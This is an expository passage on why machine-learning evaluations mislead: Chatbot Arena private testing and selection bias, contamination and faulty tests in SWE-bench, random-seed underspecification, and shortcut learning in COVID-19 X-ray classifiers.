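A single rating also covers every kind of request, so rankings can become inaccurate when the mix of requests changes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D lost to model B 90% of the time on one kind and beat it 80% of the time on the other. When the second kind became more common after D had left the contest, the final ranking put D too low and B too high. The researchers found that 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes by spring 2025, so their ratings were based on older requests.

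### Twenty-seven private versions

The Arena lets companies test unreleased models under invented names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that visited the site, prompted the anonymous models for their identity, and recorded 5,864 pairings. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from a university. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' responses to identify their makers. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

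Companies could keep these scores private and publish only the chosen version's score. To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest score. They report inconsistent results, with ten versions raising the top score by about 100 points in a summary, but 20 versions raising it by about 50 in the detailed account.

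The site's operators, LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the larger figure depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, because almost all of the simulated gain comes from assumed differences in quality between the versions. Picking the best of ten versions yields an expected gain of 100 points only if their scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of 27. After 3,000 votes, voting noise has a standard deviation of only 6 points.

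Such differences are plausible, but a version can also lead by luck. The table separates real improvement from luck for a company that tests 27 versions, and it gives each lead over the average version. The real spread of 20 points used in some rows is an example value from Singh and colleagues' appendix.

| Votes per version | Real spread (standard deviation) | Winner's expected lead | Part due to quality | Part due to luck |
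|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues call the winning model's whole lead selection bias, but only the part due to luck overstates how well the model would do with new voters. LMArena estimated that part at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

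The ranking can still be unfair to companies that test less. A company that enters one version competes against the best of a rival's 27, and a 42-point lead gives the rival 56% of the votes even if the two companies' models are equally good on average. LMArena replied that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for, but Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew this. "Quality" here also means only whatever makes Arena visitors prefer an answer.

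### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena answered that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show that identical models get substantially different ratings. That is correct, and this uncertainty is also why companies can benefit from private testing. With margins of about 21 points on each score, chance alone would separate two copies of a model by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

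In a second trial, the researchers entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both former candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably includes a real difference between the versions. However, one pair can't show how much versions usually differ.

### Fresh votes after release

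LMArena's best argument is that voting continues after a model's release. New votes help correct for luck, just as the 1,000 fresh cases expose a lucky guesser. If a version wins with 2,000 votes in testing and receives 2,000 more after release, and the site counts them equally, the part of its lead due to luck falls by about half. After 18,000 new votes, that part falls to about a tenth of its original size, while the part due to quality remains.

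In their reply, the operators promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends the label, now "preliminary", to every model that the site tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

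Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

Llama 4 also exposed a simpler problem, because Meta entered a different version from the one it released. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes could not have corrected the score, because it belonged to another model. Under the 2026 policy, a company that wants a score listed before full release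 must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

### Training for the Arena's questions

Companies whose models appear often on the Arena also collect more of its visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received less than a third.

To test how useful such data is, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training but different shares of examples from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

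| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena objected that a language model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain might not appear on the real site. Singh and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the Arena, but a model that improves on new requests from Arena visitors has learned what those visitors prefer and would keep its advantage in new votes. The problem is distribution shift, which arises when a buyer takes the rating as a measure of performance on other work.

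### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair. It must change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests hidden from the model. Some of these tests check the repair, and others check that everything else still works.

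OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each one, and kept 500. They published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon made it a standard part of their announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended that others do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

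It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description left open. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair with another name would fail.
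- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One original repair had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If no solution could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. This ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". The audit would also tend to miss tests that accept wrong repairs, because it covered tasks that o3 often failed.

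### Models that remembered the answers

A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix, and the benchmark then measures memory. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added that parameter around version 4.1.

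To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details that a model could give only if it had seen the task before. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and repair from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

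The examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI reports evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score.

A language model trained on public web pages can take in a benchmark's questions together with their answers. This contamination is a different problem from the repeated use of ImageNet's test images, where the damage was mild. Researchers using ImageNet saw only scores, which reveal very little about any single image. Retesting a contaminated model on the same questions will give the same inflated result, and splitting the questions at random won't help either.

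### New coding tasks

A natural way to check for contamination is to test the models on new questions of the same kind that appeared after their training ended. A fall in scores alone doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. Suppose two models score 75% on the old test, but 65% and 50% on the new one. Harder questions could explain the 10 points that both lost. The second model's extra 15-point drop needs another explanation, and a natural one would be that it had memorized the old questions.

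SWE-bench Pro comes close to such a check for coding, but it is not a true copy. Some of its tasks come from private commercial code. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They add that the new tasks were deliberately longer and harder, so contamination can't explain the whole gap, and we can't tell from these two scores how much of it is due to difficulty.

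OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, after the same search had found fewer and weaker signs of memorization there and no model had reproduced a complete repair. It withdrew the recommendation later that year. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that an audit found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, including tests that were too strict. The online discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Using new tasks had reduced contamination but not the faults in the tests. Those faults explain only part of the low scores, because a model could still score 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

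### Does a benchmark gain show anything?

Landgrebe and Smith go much further and argue from these problems that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is impossible. They also argue that rising benchmark scores are weak evidence against this view.

They start from the fact that a low measured error is evidence only about new cases from the same distribution. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into one fixed distribution, so people will always use a model in situations that differ from its training data, and a low measured error guarantees nothing about those situations. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that a model will work well when conditions change. Contamination, where benchmark questions appear in the training data, makes the score even weaker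 evidence.

They describe the instability in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, because a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, and the typical gambler has about 0.5% of the starting sum.

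The gamble shows that past averages can mislead, but it doesn't show that a non-ergodic process can't be learned. Because the two multipliers and their probabilities never change, anyone who estimated them from past rounds could predict both the growing average and the typical gambler's ruin. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that no one can model the systems behind human intelligence well enough, and the mathematics of measured error doesn't establish that claim.

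Low error under one distribution does not guarantee low error under another, but that is not evidence that a model will fail there. Neither the straight line nor the fourth-degree polynomial was guaranteed to be accurate outside the range of their five points, yet the line was almost exactly right there and the polynomial was badly wrong. Miller's survey of 60 distribution shifts found that accuracy usually fell, but that the better models often remained better. Researchers can measure whether a model stays accurate after a change, which depends on what the model has learned and what has changed.

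The coding audits also give the argument less support than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. They list the faulty tests among the reasons to doubt that high scores show ability, but tests that reject correct repairs make a model look worse than it is. Only the contamination makes models look better, and its size is unknown. Landgrebe and Smith concede that compromised benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination.

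They predict that machines will fail tests built from constantly renewed material, because they think machines can't handle strings of text that weren't in their training data. But in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so they can't have recalled the proofs from training. Others can also check every step of a proof directly, which avoids the problem of judging ability from an average score.

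Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics, unlike conversations and markets, has fixed rules. That would be a reasonable defence of a narrower claim about settings where the rules keep changing. The proofs don't settle that claim, but they show that models can succeed on material they haven't seen.

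## Training runs that differ only in the random seed

A test score can mislead because a company picked it from many, the model had seen the answers, or the test was faulty. Even without these problems, two models with the same score may behave very differently on data from elsewhere. Suppose an engineer trains a model, tests it once on fresh data and measures 90% accuracy, then trains it again with a different random seed and measures 90% again. Both scores are accurate, but the engineer can't use them to choose between the two models.

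A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that predict about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution P. Nothing in the procedure favours the models that would also do well on data from other distributions, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one it returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in models for images, text and medical records in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

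An overfitted model does worse on new data from P than its fit suggests, whereas models from an underspecified procedure can have sound scores under P. The Covid models that recognised posture had a different problem. The shortcut worked on their training images, so any run that fitted those images well would probably have learned it, whatever its seed. When a procedure is underspecified, the data allow both good and bad solutions, and different runs find different ones. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for variation between runs as well as for a drop in accuracy that affected every run alike.

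### One growth rate, two epidemics

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with two parameters and no neural network. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone could still catch the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

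$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infectious people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The table compares two pairs of values that give the same growth rate, for an outbreak that starts with 10 infectious people in a population of a million.

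| | β = 0.2, D = 10 | β = 0.6, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Infectious on day 30 | about 200 | about 200 |
| Largest share infectious at once | 15% | 1.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 31% |

The peak follows from the two equations. Write s and i for S/N and I/N. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs), and integrating from the start of the outbreak, where s is almost 1 and i almost 0, gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections stop rising when s = 1/(βD), so the peak is

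$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

It depends on the product βD, which is 2 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second.

If an analyst held back the last few of the first 30 days as test data, both deterministic models would predict them almost perfectly. Even after eight weeks, their counts differ by less than 10%, but one model predicts about 150,000 people infectious at the peak and the other about 15,000.

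When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early simulated data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. The model itself had generated the data, so the equations were exactly right and only the parameters were uncertain. More early counts would hardly have helped, but a separate estimate of D would have. If doctors learn from patients that people stay infectious for ten days, then β must be 0.1 + 1/10 = 0.2, and only the first forecast remains.

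### Fifty copies of one classifier

Neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to list all the combinations that fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues sampled these combinations by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check a property that the ordinary test doesn't.

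For images, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. (Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task.) One stress test applied severe artificial corruptions to the ordinary test images. Another used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

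| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet copies would typically be half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict how well it would do on corrupted images compared with the other copies. The larger network was much more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied more on every stress test than on ordinary images.

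The team found similar variation in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard set, and results vary more by chance on a smaller set. The difference was still statistically significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type.

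D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to predict which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences about two people, one identified by profession, in which the wording made clear whom the pronoun meant. The researchers measured how much each model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender, and correlated that with the share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the design. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this use of stereotypes, so a model could do the task well without them.

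### What fixing the seed does

Fixing the seed lets an engineer build the same model again under the right conditions. This is useful for finding a bug or checking a published result, but it is no reason to prefer that model. If seed 7 produces a retinal model that handles new cameras badly, training with seed 7 again will produce the same bad model. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, classifies fixing a seed for "replicability" as a risky use of seeds, and running several seeds to measure how much the results vary as a safe one.

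The seed is only one of many details that can change the outcome. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from the same seed, but multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 in one network of each pair. After 128 passes through the training data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen had reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that all sources of variation have similar effects, which they attributed to the instability of training itself.

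Hardware can introduce such a tiny change even when the seed is fixed. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. If each result is rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ from run to run. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed, lists this as one cause of variation. Even with the same seed, a Go-playing program in that benchmark needed noticeably different amounts of training to reach the same standard.

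Even in deterministic mode, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms (*Reproducibility*, 2026). Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that enforcing determinism could add an overhead of up to 746% to training.

The seed sometimes matters more than the hardware. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a question-answering system trained in short runs of 300 steps. Repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010, while changing the seed that ordered the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. The short training may explain this difference, because Jordan found that altering one weight caused much less disagreement than changing the seed in short runs, and nearly as much only in long runs.

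### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Every model was about 94% accurate, but the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, enough to look like real progress in a published comparison. To find out whether the higher-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their higher scores were mostly due to chance.

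The explanation is that different runs make their mistakes almost independently. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the mistakes were independent, 21.97% should have got both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Write ε_i for the share of runs that misclassify image i. Independent mistakes would then make the measured error vary between runs with variance

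$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small remainder is real variation in quality. From it, Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

For yes-or-no problems, the variance formula simplifies to the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases, under a condition that ensembles of neural networks roughly satisfy. A procedure with 5% error will therefore have a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.16 points on 10,000 test cases and 0.7 points on 500, even if every run is equally good. Bethard recommends optimising the seed like any other hyperparameter, but on a problem like CIFAR-10 that would mostly select the run that scored highest by chance.

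The objection applies to the small differences in D'Amour and colleagues' ordinary test scores, which they had not treated as real either. They found that the variation on ordinary ImageNet images was about what randomly distributed mistakes would produce. But the objection does not explain the results on corrupted images. With 50,000 test images, independent mistakes can give a standard deviation of at most √(1/(4 × 50,000)), or 0.22 points. The ResNet copies varied by 2.4 points on pixelated images, more than ten times that limit.

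Jordan's experiments also support the broader claim that training runs differ more on data unlike the training set. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.071 on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built. It rose to 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. These differences are real but modest. Among 50 such networks, we would expect a pair more than a point apart on sketches. Jordan found another exception in the larger version of BERT, which D'Amour and colleagues used. Over 1,000 runs fine-tuning it to recognise paraphrases, true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points even on ordinary data.

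Shift may have this effect because training leaves some parameters nearly unchanged. If a feature never appears in the training images, its weight stays at its random starting value. The feature doesn't affect results on ordinary test images but may affect results on sketches. Jordan cites a theory of this kind by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, based on a much simpler model, but regards the general question as open.

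Jordan's warning matters most for the smallest medical tests. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that diagnoses skin conditions, and accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. The variation was consistent with chance for one of those types (p = 0.29) and probably not for another (p = 0.03), but they had tested four types, so a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. They called these findings exploratory.

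### Speech recognition and its best seed

Training runs that score almost the same on ordinary test data can differ widely on shifted data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words a system gets wrong, differed by only 0.04 points between the six copies on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, it differed by 8.57 points. Choosing the copy with the best audiobook score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

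All six copies started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained with dropout turned off, so the order of the examples is a likely cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control for the hardware.

The seed also affected how unequally the model performed across groups. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six copies' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, spanned 1.76 points. A researcher who trains one model and reports that margin leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

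More training data can reduce the variation between seeds, but quantity alone does not guarantee it. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of audio compression, a design choice that sets how much detail reaches the language model. The seed caused more variation than compression on 23 of 30 measures of group differences with 460 hours of recordings, but on only six with 960 hours, which included more varied speech. However, going from 100 to 460 hours of similar clean speech increased the variation between seeds.

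Seeds can also affect accuracy more than behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three copies of a language model trained with different seeds all reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but their accuracy varied so much that comparing them overturned five conclusions already written down.

### Equal accuracy, different patients

Jordan found that ordinary runs have nearly the same true accuracy but still classify about one image in twenty differently. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues gives the rate at which two runs disagree. It assumes that, for every q, among the patients whom a share q of runs would label ill, a share q really are ill. Two runs chosen at random disagree about such a patient with probability 2q(1 − q). A single run labels a healthy patient ill with probability q(1 − q) and an ill patient healthy with the same probability, so its chance of error is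 also 2q(1 − q). Under this condition, a procedure with 10% error produces models that disagree about 10% of patients, even with no distribution shift.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured disagreement between such models on medical images. Their main experiment covered five kinds of image, from blood cells to chest X-rays, and four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The accuracy of 998 of the 1,000 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best model in their group. But the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

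Both findings need qualification. The breast ultrasound test had only 156 images, so it could miss differences in accuracy of up to 16 points between models. A more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image, found many more differences, although comparing every model with the luckiest of 50 exaggerates them. The 50% figure also counts an image as disputed if just one of the 50 models classifies it differently from the rest. Still, a hospital normally uses one model, and some of its patients would have received a different diagnosis if that model had been trained with another seed.

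The same problem arises in lending. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept, and borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe how hard it is for the lender to defend the decision. Having many equally accurate models can also be an advantage. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses searching among them for one that treats groups more equally. The BERT results suggest that such a search could succeed, since some models relied much less on stereotypes and were no less accurate.

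### Stress tests, constraints and ensembles

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the model's intended use. Some tests compare results across subgroups, such as skin types. Others use data from a new source, such as a different camera. A third kind changes a detail of the input that shouldn't affect the output and checks whether it does. A good result on one stress test is only weak evidence that a model will do well on another, because scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated in the BERT models. Keeping the best of 50 copies by stress-test score also introduces selection bias, so the chosen copy needs a new stress test.

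Another remedy is to give the training procedure information that the data lack, as the doctors' estimate of D did in the epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed laboratory results that were not directly relevant. Accuracy fell by different amounts for different models. Two models that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. But a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the engineers could remove that source of instability without losing accuracy on that test.

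Engineers may not know in advance which features to remove. Teney and colleagues therefore train several models at once and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input, which forces them to use different features. This can uncover useful features that models ignore in ordinary training. Someone still has to use expert knowledge or data from the new setting to decide which models to trust.

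Combining the models avoids choosing one, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that a plain average includes the models that do badly elsewhere, so a carefully chosen single model may do better. Lockfisch and colleagues tried a stricter rule, under which an ensemble of two, five or ten models answers only if all its members agree and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. The rule usually made the answers more accurate and more consistent across ensembles, but consistency fell in some of the breast ultrasound tests.

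However, the ensemble answers fewer cases. If 90% of all possible training runs would label a patient healthy, ten randomly chosen models will all do so only 35% of the time. The rule also misses mistakes that the models share. Among the chest X-rays, Lockfisch and colleagues found images that the models consistently misclassified, and an ensemble would give the doctor those wrong labels as confident answers.

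## Hospital models that never change

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model gets one of the many versions that the same training procedure could have produced. That version often stays the same for years while patients, equipment and medical practice change. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, calls such a model "locked". Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that doesn't change with use and gives "the same result each time the same input is applied". An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so an update can change its output for the same input.

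Locking a model guarantees that the hospital is running the version the regulator reviewed. Two doctors who submit the same scan get the same result, and an engineer investigating a mistake can reproduce it. But the definition doesn't specify whether the result is correct or what happens when the inputs change, as they did when the retinal model received scans from an unfamiliar camera.

In 2019, nearly all the AI devices the FDA had authorised were locked, and a maker would probably have needed a new review to change one significantly. This kept out untested changes, but it also made faulty models slower to repair.

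### X-rays from different sources

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this type of model to find out what it had learned.

Images of infected patients were scarce, so the earlier groups had combined separate collections. Most of their positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from a US government hospital, which had published 112,120 of them. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also separated infected from uninfected patients. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can succeed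 just by recognising which collection an image came from.

The researchers also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same regional system. They trained a standard network on each dataset, then tested each network on held-out patients from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

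Plain accuracy would be useless here. Fewer than 0.3% of the images in the first dataset were positive, so a model that declared everyone healthy would be more than 99.7% accurate. The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DeGrave and colleagues obtained these averages:

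| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They describe the first model as losing half its performance, which is about right if we count only performance above 0.5. By the same measure, the Valencia model lost about 60%, so taking all the images from one region had not helped.

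The researchers took the usual precautions against overfitting. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data and saved each network at the point in training where its validation score was highest. The networks did almost perfectly on new patients from the same dataset, so they had not simply memorised their training images. But the validation images contained the same differences between sources as the training images, so a network that exploited those differences scored higher.

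### Letters, arrows and shoulders

To find out what the networks were responding to, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a model's output. If f is the output for image x, the contribution of pixel i is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here x′ is a random negative image from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In effect, the calculation fades the negative image into x and measures how much each pixel changes the output along the way. The pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the negative images.

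Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted arrows left over from published figures or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which were styled differently in each collection. Others highlighted the edges of the image or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

The researchers then altered images to check whether these features mattered. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive image. They compared this with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive image's probability as much, and only four raised the negative image's probability more.

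Shoulders also tended to be closer to the top in positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These single examples show that a marker or shoulder position can have a large effect, but not how often either one decides the result.

To search more broadly, the researchers trained another pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain real signs of disease. But they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

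DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance between datasets. Simpler models showed the same drop. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. This raised the Valencia model's AUC on the other dataset only from 0.70 to 0.74.

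These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why a random split misses a shortcut

A random split leaves the same coincidence in the training and test sets, as it did with the models that recognised posture. A larger test set only measures more precisely how well the shortcut works on that dataset.

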